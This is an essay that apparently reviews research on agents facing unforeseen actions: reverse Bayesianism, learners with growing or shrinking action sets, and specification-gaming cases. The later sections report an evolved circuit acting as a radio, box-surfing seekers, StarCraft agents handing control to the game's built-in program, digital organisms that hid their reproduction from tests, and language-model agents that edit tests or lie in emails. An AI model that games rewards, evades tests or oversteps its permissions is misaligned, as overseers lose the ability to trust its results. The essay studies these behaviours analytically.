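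The governor was certain of his model, so he saw no value in experimenting and made the discovery by accident. The paper then considers an agent who suspects that her models are incomplete without knowing how. For each action a, she has a probability ξ(a) that it will lead to something she can't explain. She also has a value v* for learning something unforeseeable, which is her best guess at what the rest of her future would be worth after such a surprise. The action is then worth

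ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × V(a),

where V(a) is its immediate payoff plus the discounted value of what follows if nothing inexplicable happens. A further rule specifies how she revises ξ after each observation. There is no separate explore action, and any ordinary action may bring a surprise.

Another of the paper's examples shows how this works. An imaginary tribe performs a ritual every morning because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They value a day with the ritual and a sunrise at 9, and a day with neither at 0. Suppose they count each day's payoff at 90% of the previous day's. Performing the ritual forever is then worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90, and skipping it once is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 if the day goes as they expect. If they see no chance of a surprise from the ritual itself and would skip it only once, they should do so if

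ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × 81 > 90, or v* > 81 + 9/ξ.

With a 10% chance of a surprise, v* has to exceed 171, nearly twice the value of the ritual. If they value each day at 99% of the one before, the ritual is worth 900 and v* has to exceed only 981. Patient people therefore need much less optimism about the unknown to try something new. The paper also argues that novelty is attractive only when the familiar options are poor.

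If the tribe never skips the ritual, its suspicion can last indefinitely. The paper calls this an introspective steady state. The agent's best action stays the same, and what she sees changes neither her beliefs about the models she knows nor her estimates of the chance of surprise. As with Ben's placeholder, the result depends on an assumed value.

The model also uses the same v* for every action, so it can't represent a belief that one action's unforeseen results would be worse than another's. This matters less for the governor if only the bounty could surprise him, and only when he first offers it. With a discount factor of 0.9, he values a bounty that works at −10 and doing nothing at −20. If a surprise gives him −5 for one period and he then returns to −2 per period, an accurate v* would be −5 + 0.9 × (−20) = −23. He should still offer the bounty unless he thinks the chance of a surprise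 is above 77%, because he can withdraw it after one bad period. If the extra snakes were permanent and he got −5 in every later period, v* would be −50, and he should not offer the bounty if he thinks the chance is above 25%. Exploring in an MDPU never has this risk, because it leaves the state unchanged.

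## Learners whose list of actions grows

A learner that has found a new action, by exploring or by accident, must decide how much of what it knew still applies. If it starts again from nothing, it loses everything it has learned, but if it leaves its old beliefs and habits unchanged, its plans won't include the new action. Economists have mostly studied what should happen to the learner's probabilities, while computer scientists have studied what should happen to its data and to its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each state.

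### Keeping the odds

Bayes' rule cannot give a newly discovered possibility a positive probability, because it never raises a probability from zero. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the possibilities a person already had in mind should keep their relative odds. Suppose she gives two possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then discovers a third and gives it 0.2. The first two share the remaining 0.8 in the same ratio of 3 to 2, so her new probabilities are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.2. In general, if the new possibility gets probability δ, she multiplies each old probability by 1 − δ. The proposal is called reverse Bayesianism because Bayes' rule would undo this change if she later learned that the third possibility was false, dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 to give 0.6 and 0.4 again.

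The main assumption behind the rule is that if two bets pay the same whenever the new possibility comes true, discovering it should not change which bet she prefers. This assumption doesn't determine the size of δ, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 would satisfy the rule equally well. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't supply a person's starting probabilities either.

A new action splits each of the model's existing states, whereas a new outcome adds new states alongside them. A state specifies what every action would lead to, so two actions with two possible outcomes give four states. Adding a third outcome to these would give nine states, while adding a third action instead would give eight. Suppose the household robot discovers that it can slide a mug along the counter. Each old state splits into one where sliding would work and one where it wouldn't, and the old state's probability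 is divided between them. The robot's estimates for carrying slowly and carrying fast therefore stay at 0.99 and 0.90.

If the learner instead discovers that a mug carried slowly may arrive chipped, and gives this outcome a probability of 0.1, its estimate for an undamaged arrival falls from 0.99 to 0.891 and its estimate for a breakage falls from 0.01 to 0.009. The odds of an undamaged arrival against a breakage are still 99 to 1.

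The robot also needs to know how the new action relates to the old ones. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows that the rule fixes all the new probabilities if the actions succeed or fail independently and the learner knows how likely each new result is. If sliding works with probability 0.8, the chance that sliding and slow carrying would both work is 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792. But a wet mug makes both actions riskier, and then the robot would also have to learn how their results are correlated.

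### When the odds should change

The philosopher Anna Mahtani gives a counterexample in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021). A guest is staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord. The guest hears singing from the shower and thinks Bob and the landlord are equally likely to be the singer. Bob is the only tenant she has thought of, so she also gives probability ½ to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to her that there may be another tenant. If she still thinks the landlord is as likely to be the singer as Bob, and as likely as "a tenant", then Bob must be as likely as "a tenant", which leaves zero probability that the other tenant is singing.

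Karni and Vierø's rule avoids this result because it preserves only the odds between states, and "a tenant is singing" now includes a new state. But the rule doesn't specify what the old states were, so somebody has to decide. A guest who had thought in terms of Bob and the landlord might move to 0.4 for each and 0.2 for the other tenant. If she had thought in terms of a tenant and the landlord, she would leave the landlord at 0.5 and divide the rest between the two tenants.

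In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that the odds between the old states should sometimes change. In their example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair and are not just friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for him, which he had not thought of. An affair should now seem less likely, compared with friendship, than it did before.

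One reply is to apply the rule to his beliefs from before he saw any evidence, then go through the evidence again. Suppose he began with probabilities of 0.1 for an affair and 0.9 for friendship, and thought such a visit was 50% likely if they were having an affair and 2% likely if they were friends. (All numbers here are illustrative.) When he thinks of the party, he gives it a tenth of the probability of friendship, and a visit is 50% likely if they are planning one.

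| | Affair : friendship before the visit | Chance of the visit if friends | Probability of an affair after the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before he thinks of a party | 1 : 9 | 0.02 | 74% |
| After he thinks of a party | 1 : 9 | 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068 | 45% |

The starting odds stay the same, as the rule requires, while the odds after the evidence change. This reply seems right to me, but it works only for someone who still remembers the evidence.

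 A learner that has stored only its current beliefs has nothing to go back to.

Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the model so that discovering a new outcome can also reduce the probability of some old states to zero.

### A laboratory test

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested the rule on 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. An urn held 36 balls worth 190 tokens and 24 worth 80, but the participants did not know how many there were of each. They watched 20 draws with replacement and estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters then revealed a hidden second urn, which held 15 balls with a new prize, worth 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others. They emptied it into the first urn, which changed the true shares from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.48, 0.32 and 0.2, and asked for new estimates.

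Some participants had heard that the original urn contained "two and only two prizes". The experimenters warned the others that they might add new balls. In all four combinations of warning and prize, the estimates for the old prizes fell, typically by about 0.10 for the 80-token prize and 0.13 for the 190-token prize, while the correct reductions were 0.08 and 0.12. The average ratio between the two estimates moved by less than 0.04. Only the group with a warning and a high prize showed a statistically significant departure from the rule, and it was small.

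These are averages, and only 68 of the 343 participants in this comparison kept their ratio exactly constant. The test was also easy for the rule, because everyone could see that the old balls were still in the urn. Becker and colleagues point out that anyone who used that information properly had to keep the odds unchanged. Steele and Stefánsson's example is harder because the discovery changes what the earlier evidence meant. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the whole regime might have changed, people eventually gave up their old model for a completely different one.

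The experiment also measured how much people suspected that they had not seen every prize. Their estimates did not have to add up to 100%, so they could leave room for unseen prizes. Even with the warning, 182 of 193 participants left no room, though 27 of them left some after the surprise. Becker and colleagues describe a second experiment, in which 174 students drew marbles from virtual urns and gave an explicit probability for any unseen colour after each draw. That probability fell as they drew more marbles, but about a third of them still expected a new colour after 30 draws. Asking directly about unseen colours may have encouraged them to expect one.

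### Keeping the data

In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides (2019) built an agent that starts without some of the variables and actions that matter and has to add them to its model. The model is a factored MDP, which describes each state by the values of several variables, such as whether a mug is wet or the sink is full. The agent learns from its own trials and from an expert, who may mention a variable or action missing from its model. For example, if a household robot's owner says it should have dried the mug first, the robot learns that drying is possible and that wetness may matter. It then adds both to its model and works out what depends on what.

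An expert tells Innes and Lascarides's agent about actions missing from its list, whereas the explore action reveals new actions at random. Their agent reached optimal behaviour in a problem with around a million states, compared with about 1,000 in the robot-walking work of Rong and colleagues. They found that it learned faster if it kept what it already knew when it made a discovery. The method needs an expert who already knows the missing action, so it can't discover actions that nobody knows.

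An earlier paper on this approach, *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018), specifies which data an agent can still use after a discovery. The agent can't go back and observe a variable it was unaware of at the time. If the robot has carried 1,000 mugs before learning that wetness matters, its records do not show which mugs were wet. A new action is easier to handle because the paper assumes that an agent unaware of an action was not performing it. The robot can therefore mark all 1,000 trips as "did not dry the mug" and keep using the data.

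The paper acknowledges that this assumption does not hold in every problem. It would fail for a robot that had sometimes swept mugs into a cupboard by accident while its records listed every trip as carrying, because the records would mix two actions under one name.

### Carrying a policy over

In *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that receives new actions from outside, as a recommender system does when a shop adds products. In their "lifelong MDP", the states and rewards stay the same while batches of actions arrive between episodes. Each action corresponds to a point in a space that the agent can't see, and actions at nearby points have similar effects. For a robot's movements, the coordinates might be distance and direction.

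A policy that uses only the available actions then falls short of the best policy over the whole space by at most

γρεR / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one, R is the largest possible reward, and ρ limits how fast effects change between neighbouring actions. The paper defines ε by comparing available actions with one another, but for the result to hold, ε must be the largest distance from any possible action to the nearest available one. Under the paper's definition, two almost identical actions would make ε tiny even if the best action were far away.

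For example, if the actions lie on a line of length 1, with γ = 0.9, ρ = 2 and R = 1, ten evenly spread actions give an ε of 0.05 and a maximum shortfall of 9. That is not very informative, because no two policies can differ by more than 20. A hundred evenly spread actions reduce the maximum to 0.9. If new actions keep arriving in every part of the space, the shortfall eventually disappears.

The algorithm, LAICA, separates deciding what effect to aim for from choosing an action that produces it. One component looks at the state and picks a point in an estimated action space. Another turns that point into an available action. When a batch of new actions arrives, learning proceeds in two steps:

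- The agent adapts the second component. It looks at pairs of successive states and learns to identify which action led from one to the other. This places actions with similar effects close together, and it requires no rewards.
- The agent then holds that component fixed and improves the first by ordinary reinforcement learning.

In a maze, an agent that already knows it should head north-east can use a new north-easterly step as soon as it learns what the step does.

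Chandak and colleagues tested LAICA in a maze with 256 movements and in simulated recommender systems for 1,498 video tutorials and 1,843 software tools. They built the simulated users from records of 29 million and 1.75 billion clicks, respectively. Each agent started with a random fifth of the actions and received another fifth at each of four later points. One comparison agent started from scratch after every change, and another kept its policy and added parameters for the new actions. The better version of LAICA performed almost twice as well as either in all three tests.

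LAICA was already ahead before the first batch of new actions arrived, so some of its advantage has nothing to do with them. The actions were also divided at random, which made each batch resemble the last. Chandak and colleagues do not expect the method to work well when new actions are unrelated to old ones, as with a completely new category of product. Sweeping a mug into a cupboard could be such a case for a robot that had only carried mugs. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) later presented the same model and algorithm in a wider treatment of recommender systems.

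### Taking actions away

Chandak and colleagues suggest that their method could also cope with losing an action, by using the remaining action whose effect is most similar. That may not be enough against an opponent who adapts. Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, removed actions from one player halfway through training. The preprint's main test is Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which each player puts in one chip and can then pass or bet. "Bet" also means calling an opponent's bet, so a player who loses that action in every situation can only check, or fold if the opponent bets.

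| What the first player loses | Average result per hand when both players keep learning | Average result when both use a fixed equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.034 | −0.053 |
| The opening bet only | −0.065 | −0.053 |
| Every bet and call | −0.926 | −0.221 |

A calculation explains the collapse in the last row. The best response to a player who always folds is to bet every hand and win one chip. Kujur's learner explores on 15% of its moves by choosing at random between two actions, so the opponent does not bet 7.5% of the time. In those hands the players compare cards and the first player breaks even on average, so the expected loss is 0.925 chips per hand. The same calculation gives 0.975 with 5% exploration and 0.85 with 30%, and both match Kujur's results.

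The opponent could always bet every hand, but this became so profitable only when the first player could no longer call. A fixed opponent does not exploit the change, so the loss in the right-hand column is much smaller. When Kujur restored the missing actions, the first player's results recovered fully, reportedly within four hands. Its stored estimates for betting had probably survived, since it could not update them while the action was unavailable.

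Kujur concludes that keeping one real choice at a point that play reaches prevents collapse. The Kuhn poker result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the game has an equilibrium in which the first player never opens with a bet, so a good player can do just as well without that option. Kujur's proposition also guarantees an improvement only if the remaining choice is worth more than the forced move. Removing cooperation from a repeated prisoner's dilemma left no choice but caused no collapse, since defecting was already the equilibrium action. In a cooperative matching game, forcing one player to use a single action reduced the average reward only from 1.57 to 1.44.

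Kujur also says that training against a larger population of opponents steadily helps the weakened player, but the reported losses rise with the number of opponents, from 0.275 against three to 0.418 against five and 0.598 against fifteen.

### Known controls and unlisted ones

In Kujur's and Chandak's experiments, the experimenter changes the list of actions and the learner has to adjust. A learner can also have the full list from the start without knowing what any of the actions do. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, puts agents in this position with small interactive games. The agent gets a few controls and no instructions, and has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning.

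A score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how well an agent learns the effects of the controls it is given. In an MDP, this means learning the transitions and rewards for a known set of actions. Even a perfect score would not show whether the agent could find a control missing from its list. A game with an undocumented key would come closer to testing that, but the key would be missing only from the agent's list, because the designers would have to put it there and know what it did. Designers cannot plant an action in a benchmark if they have not thought of it.

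## Evolved circuits and hide-and-seek agents that used unmodelled physics

Designers usually learn of such an action only after a system has used it. Two well-documented examples are an evolved circuit from 2002 and hide-and-seek agents from 2019. In both cases, the researchers knew every input their system could use but did not know all the effects those inputs could have.

### Electronics designed by trial and error

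Hardware evolution produced the circuit. In this method, a computer generates many random circuit designs, tests each one on a physical, reconfigurable device and scores its behaviour. It then combines and alters the best designs to produce the next generation.

Adrian Thompson used the method in the 1990s on a small corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip in which software sets the connections between logic cells. The chip had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. An engineer would normally measure time with a counter, a timer or a network of resistors and capacitors, but Thompson's circuit had none of these. According to *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002), it relied on feedback loops and a subtle analogue effect, possibly stray capacitance, that made delays inside the chip depend on the input frequency.

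Each cell of such a chip is a group of transistors whose voltages vary continuously. Standard design rules keep that variation from affecting the result, which lets engineers treat the cell as a logic gate that is either on or off. Thompson did not impose those rules, so his circuits could use behaviour that this description leaves out.

### An oscillator that was really a radio

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, with a target of 25,000 times a second. Oscillators usually get their timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he left them out. He built a board on which programmable switches could connect ten transistors in any pattern, and let an evolutionary algorithm choose the switch settings.

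A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so a score based only on oscillation gave the search nothing to start from. Layzell therefore rewarded any output at all, even noise. The score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

if the average frequency f was above 60 Hz, and just a otherwise. Here a is the average strength of the output, f_target is 25 kHz, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples. The constant k converts frequency to voltage, so that 25 kHz corresponds to 3 volts.

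If we measure a in volts too, a perfect oscillator with an output of 0.1 volts scores 3.1. A weak signal of 0.03 volts that averages 24 kHz, with its lowest sample at 90% of its highest, scores 0.03 + 0.9 × 2.88 = 2.62. The score therefore depends mostly on the signal's frequency, and it does not require the circuit to generate the signal itself.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. But on an oscilloscope, some other high-scoring circuits showed a signal of only 10 to 50 millivolts, whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from PCs in the laboratory. The 20 samples covered only two milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

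To pick up radio waves, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch provided a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close, stayed high while they remained there, and fell if they were earthed. This confirmed the high resistance of the input but is weaker evidence about where the signals came from. Bird and Layzell write only that "it seems" the circuits had amplified radio signals.

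Layzell set the 60 Hz limit so that a circuit could not earn points for picking up the hum of British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz, but the search found another kind of interference.

The primitive actions were the switch settings, and Layzell knew all of them. The circuit was meant to generate a steady wave, but it received one from nearby PCs instead, which was not a listed action. A complete list of switch settings would not have revealed this action, because the same settings would have received nothing in a room without PCs. The designer was unaware of the radio, and the evolutionary algorithm had no model of the board or the room, since it handled only settings and scores.

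Before the radio, some evolved circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because they used it as a path to earth. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite extensive filtering of the power supply. After a reset, these oscillators worked again whether the iron was on or off, but only if the switches were set in the original order.

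Even the circuits that oscillated as intended were hard to explain. Replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%. A simulated version did not oscillate, although the simulation included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected.

### Why a simulation would not have found the radio

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced this result. A programmer has to specify how each part of the surroundings affects the circuit, and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant. Nobody simulating an oscillator would have included the PCs. Bird and Layzell think that a device can develop a new sense only if it operates in the physical world, its parts have no fixed roles, and those parts respond to many kinds of stimulus.

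They knew of only one earlier device that met these conditions, which the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate and passed a limited current through them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it was weak. When the device responded as he wanted, he rewarded it with more current, which let more threads grow. In about half a day it learned to tell a 50 Hz sound from a 100 Hz one, although Pask had not given it a microphone or specified what an ear should look like.

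Work in software has mostly stayed within the senses the designer specified. Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, observes that simulated organisms can't evolve ways of interacting with their surroundings beyond those the designer provides. *Metasensor* (2024) reports that research on evolving robot sensors often amounts to choosing a combination of sensors from the designer's library.

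This limit applies to senses and primitive actions. A simulation's rules can still allow actions that its programmer never thought of, as the hide-and-seek agents showed.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and two ramps. Each team had one to three players. In each time step, an agent could do three things:

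- move, by choosing a force along each horizontal axis and a turning force
- grab the nearest object
- lock an object in place, so that only the agent's own team could unlock it.

The hiders received a reward of +1 in each time step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. An episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents were not rewarded for touching boxes or ramps.

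| Strategy | Team | Episodes played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Start of training |
| Building forts out of boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using ramps to climb into the forts | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far from the fort | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Riding on boxes | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking every box before building | Hiders | Later still |

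The seekers could still climb a locked ramp where it stood, so they learned to drag a box to it, climb from the ramp onto the box, ride the box across the arena to the fort and jump in. Baker and colleagues called this "surfing". They had expected the fourth strategy, locking the ramps, to be the last, since it seemed to deprive the seekers of their only tool.

A person standing on a trolley can't cross a room by holding on to the trolley and pushing against it, because the forces on the person and the trolley cancel. In the simulation, the move action applied a force to the agent's body with no opposite force on anything else, whether or not the agent was touching the ground. Grabbing a box fixed the agent to it, so an agent that grabbed the box beneath it and then moved would take the box along. If the force is F, the resistance from the floor is R, and the agent and box have masses m and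 M, both accelerate at (F − R)/(m + M).

The researchers had listed all the primitive actions: a force, a grab and a lock. Their accompanying list of described actions included running, dragging and barricading, but not riding a box, or "surfing". The name "move" suggests walking, which requires ground to push against, but the interface accepted a force that didn't require any. The simulator applied that force exactly as the action was defined, so the mistake was in what the designers thought the action would let an agent do, and not in the physics simulator, where Dharna and colleagues place the bug.

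Hiders also found a flaw in the simulator. They could force a ramp through the arena wall and out of the seekers' reach by pushing it into a corner at the right angle.

One of the hiders' surprising strategies didn't rely on any error in the simulation, so fixing the physics would not have prevented it. In a variant of the game, seekers tried to collect 50 pellets of food and hiders tried to protect it. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and box them in. The designers had thought of the seekers as opponents and overlooked that they were also objects the hiders could move.

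### How far the stages resemble a discovery process

In Schipper's discovery process, each round of play can reveal an action to some player and so change the next round. The hide-and-seek stages follow a similar pattern, in which each team's successful strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve. Hiders have no reason to lock ramps until seekers use them, and seekers have little reason to ride boxes while they can drag a ramp to the fort.

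But both teams could apply forces, grab and lock from the first episode, so they did not lack any actions in Schipper's sense. They did not know which sequences of actions were useful, and they learned this through repeated play rather than by seeing an action once. The hiders needed about 10 million more episodes to develop a defence against ramps, whereas the principal in the delegation game discovers the middle action in a single round.

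Unlike Schipper's players, the hide-and-seek agents didn't reason about each other. Rational hiders who understood the arena would have foreseen that seekers would use ramps and surf on boxes. They would have locked everything they could before the first seeker moved, and most of the stages would never have occurred. Instead, the agents varied their behaviour at random and repeated whatever had earned a higher reward. This is slow, but it can lead to actions that rational players would never try, such as the agent's move left in the extended delegation game.

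Tada's players, who don't assume that anyone is rational, are closer to these agents, but they never forget an action they have seen. Neural networks can forget what they have learned. When Baker and colleagues tested agents from different stages on other tasks, those from the first stage were very good at keeping track of hidden boxes, but later ones had lost this ability. The proof that discovery must end depends on players never forgetting, so it doesn't apply to these agents.

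Baker and colleagues think the game probably has no seventh stage, because the number of possible strategies in the arena is limited. They judged this from watching the game, and had made a similar judgement about the fourth stage. The scores had not settled at the sixth stage, and the hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all.

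The concept of a discovery process fits the researchers better than the agents, because the researchers were unaware of some actions, learned of them by watching, and changed the game in response. Dharna and colleagues report that the first version of the arena had no boundary, and that the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the arena and added a penalty for leaving it.

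What the researchers discovered also depended on how long they ran the training. In one measurement, their standard set-up took 132 million episodes, or 34 hours, to reach the fourth stage. If they had stopped there, they would have had no evidence that surfing was possible. Agents trained with much smaller batches of data never got that far.

### Whether an algorithm can find a new use

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no algorithm can find a truly new use for anything. Their argument starts from affordances, the opportunities or obstacles that surroundings present to a creature with goals. A screwdriver can tighten a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and nobody could write a complete list of its uses. One use also doesn't imply another. Knowing that an engine block can serve as a paperweight would not lead anyone to the idea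 of cracking coconuts on its corners.

They say an algorithm works by deduction from objects, properties and operations that somebody has defined for it. It can combine these in a vast number of ways, but it can't discover a property that its definitions don't contain at least implicitly. They conclude that organisms can do something no algorithm can, and that artificial general intelligence is impossible with current kinds of programs.

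Roli and colleagues apply the argument to robots too. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut and has only an engine block. By moving at random, it might learn that the block is hard and sharp. But success would be a matter of "blind luck", because the robot would not know that it needed these properties and, if the task took several steps, could not tell that it was making progress until the last one.

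The hide-and-seek simulator's rules for forces and grabbing imply that an agent can ride a box, so surfing was implicit in the simulator from the beginning, just as a chess program's surprising moves follow from the rules of chess. But if "implicit" covers every consequence of the rules, no simulated agent could ever count as finding something new. Calling an action implicit then gives designers no reassurance, because the predefined space includes actions they have never thought of.

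To surf, the seeker also had to fetch a box, climb a ramp, step across, grab the box and push, and none of these steps earned a reward by itself. The agents had already learned to move boxes and climb ramps for other reasons, so they did not have to find the whole sequence by chance, though luck played a part over 380 million episodes. Competition between the teams supplied intermediate steps that the robot with the coconut lacks.

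The radio is harder for Roli and colleagues to explain, because no programmer had defined the laboratory. The algorithm's definitions covered switch settings and scores but not radio waves, PCs or aerials, even implicitly, and the search still produced a circuit that used all three. Bird and Layzell agree with Roli and colleagues that a simulation limits a system to interactions somebody has specified, but argue that a search on physical devices can use anything that affects the score.

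The algorithm never knew it had made a radio. People worked that out with an oscilloscope. People also chose the algorithm's goal, just as researchers supplied the reward in hide-and-seek. This supports the view of Roli and colleagues that algorithms do not set their own goals or understand what they find, but not the stronger claim that they can't exploit new uses. That claim rests on the assumption that a search needs a list of uses to choose from, when it needs only a way to vary behaviour and a score.

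Roli and colleagues also argue that AI systems are not agents because their actions do not arise from the history of their internal organisation. A commenter in the online discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that this history seems to be another name for memory, which a trained network has in its weights. The objection applies to the seekers, whose behaviour depended on hundreds of millions of earlier episodes.

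Their argument is stronger on how complex such systems can become. They note that simulations of evolution always seem to get stuck at some level of complexity, and Baker and colleagues expect the same of hide-and-seek.

### Other simulated and physical cases

Dharna and colleagues group both stories with other cases where a system avoided its task by exploiting its surroundings. In a simple example from 2019, researchers were training agents to control small armies in StarCraft II, and the rising rewards suggested that the agents were learning to fight. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that the agents had instead learned to leave the area where they had control. The game's built-in program then took over the army and fought competently for them. The agents could only give orders to their units, but those orders could also hand over command, which nobody had thought of as a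 move. The team changed the rules at the boundary so that the built-in program no longer took over.

While the researchers looked only at rewards, they were like a principal who sees an agent's results but not its actions. The rewards were what they would have expected from successful training. Layzell's scores were similarly uninformative, and it became clear what the circuit was doing only when somebody looked at the signal on an oscilloscope.

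Simulated humanoids usually learn to walk under a rule that ends the attempt when the torso drops too low. Batra and colleagues (2024) deliberately turned this rule off while searching for as many different gaits as possible, which they classified by how long each foot touched the ground. They assumed that a value near zero was impossible because a walker has to put its feet down. However, the humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and barely using its feet. It used the usual motor commands, but the rule had previously ended every attempt before this way of moving could develop.

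Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) encountered the opposite problem, an action that existed in the model but not in the world. They trained a neural network to predict what happens next in the video game Doom, then trained an agent to play inside its predictions. The agent found a way of moving that stopped monsters from shooting and made fireballs disappear as they formed. The strategy would fail in the real game, where moving that way doesn't have these effects. Schipper's framework can't represent this case because his players never imagine actions that don't exist.

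A tokamak is a machine that uses magnets to confine plasma, an extremely hot gas. Researchers trained a controller to operate the magnetic coils of a tokamak in Switzerland, and it kept the plasma stable for two seconds. Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders, said in an interview that the controller did this with coils intended for another purpose. Human engineers avoided using them this way because of the mechanical strain. The physicists were impressed but asked the team not to do it again because it might damage the machine.

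The controller had found a new use for existing coils, all of which were on its list of primitive actions. The engineers could have described this use but had not thought to forbid it. The team took the coils involved off the list and retrained the controller, which then stabilised the plasma without straining the machine. This was an unusually simple fix, because the harmful action depended on a few inputs the controller could do without. The same fix would not have worked for the seekers, which needed the move and grab actions for ordinary play.

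In one case from the same group, a language model got help from a person. That case belongs with the language-model agents in the next section.

### What 26 anecdotes can show

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 such stories, covering the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts from researchers, and the rest come from interviews, papers and other public sources. The collection concentrates on surprises that arose during other research, and mostly leaves out staged tests of whether a system will deceive or manipulate people.

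It is a sequel to a 2020 collection by Joel Lehman and colleagues on evolutionary computation and artificial life. In one story from that collection, researchers tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster by testing each mutant in isolation and discarding any that reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved not to reproduce when given the inputs used in the test. In another, a six-legged robot flipped onto its back to travel without its feet touching the ground, much like the humanoid that travelled on its hips.

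These collections show that unlisted actions occur in many kinds of system and are useful for working out how, but they can't show how often. Dharna and colleagues say that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace", and that creativity and even mischief are the rule for AI agents. But they chose cases for being surprising, and did not count the projects in which nothing surprising happened. Twenty-six cases could come from 260 projects, a rate of one in ten, or from 26,000, a rate of one in a thousand.

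There could also be many more cases than those published. Researchers noticed the radio and the StarCraft trick because they looked at more than the score. If a system earned the expected reward in an unexpected way and nobody examined it, it would not appear in any collection.

Dharna and colleagues write that a system that can achieve its goal by reaching outside its intended limits "will do so". Their account of the radio leaves out the ten runs that produced real oscillators under the same scoring rule. The original papers are more informative about how often systems reach outside their limits, because they describe other runs too. However, Bird and Layzell do not report how many of the remaining ten runs produced radios.

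Baker and colleagues trained agents in seven versions of the arena with different amounts of random variation. All six stages, including surfing, appeared in the three versions with randomly placed walls. In the four versions without walls, agents never got past the fourth stage, and in three of those they stopped at the second, even though they had the same move and grab actions. How often a system finds an unlisted action therefore depends heavily on the environment where it learns, so a rate measured in one arena may be badly wrong for another.

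## Language-model agents acting outside the scope of their tasks

A language model has only one control, writing the next token (a word or part of a word), whereas the hide-and-seek agents had three (move, grab and lock). If software passes the model's text to a computer and returns the results, the model becomes an agent that can run programs, search the web and send messages. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a 20-token command could take 10¹⁰⁰ forms, the same as the number of ten-second movements the robot arm could make.

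A language-model agent can write any string, so a list of its primitive actions rules nothing out. The designer instead has task instructions, permissions that determine what the computer will carry out, and unwritten expectations. These can differ widely. For example, an assistant arranging a meeting may have permission to send any email from its user's account, while the user expects, without saying so, that it won't lie about a funeral to make a busy colleague change her plans.

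A language-model agent may know of such actions from the start. The seekers learned to ride boxes only through long trial and error, but language models learn from internet text that describes many frauds, break-ins and ways of cheating in exams. As in the delegation game, the designer may be the only party who has not thought of the action. A language model can also act through other people. The collection by Dharna and colleagues includes a model that got help from a person, and no list of the model's own controls would cover what that person could do.

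### What the designer had in mind

Suppose a manager asks an agent to fix a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent edits the tests instead. The manager could have been in any of three situations.

| The manager | Model that fits | What she learns if she finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Never thought of editing the tests | Unawareness | The action exists |
| Thought of it, but believed the files were locked or the agent wouldn't try | Misspecified beliefs | The action is possible, or likelier than she believed |
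| Thought of it and told the agent not to | Ordinary hidden action | The agent does it despite the instruction |

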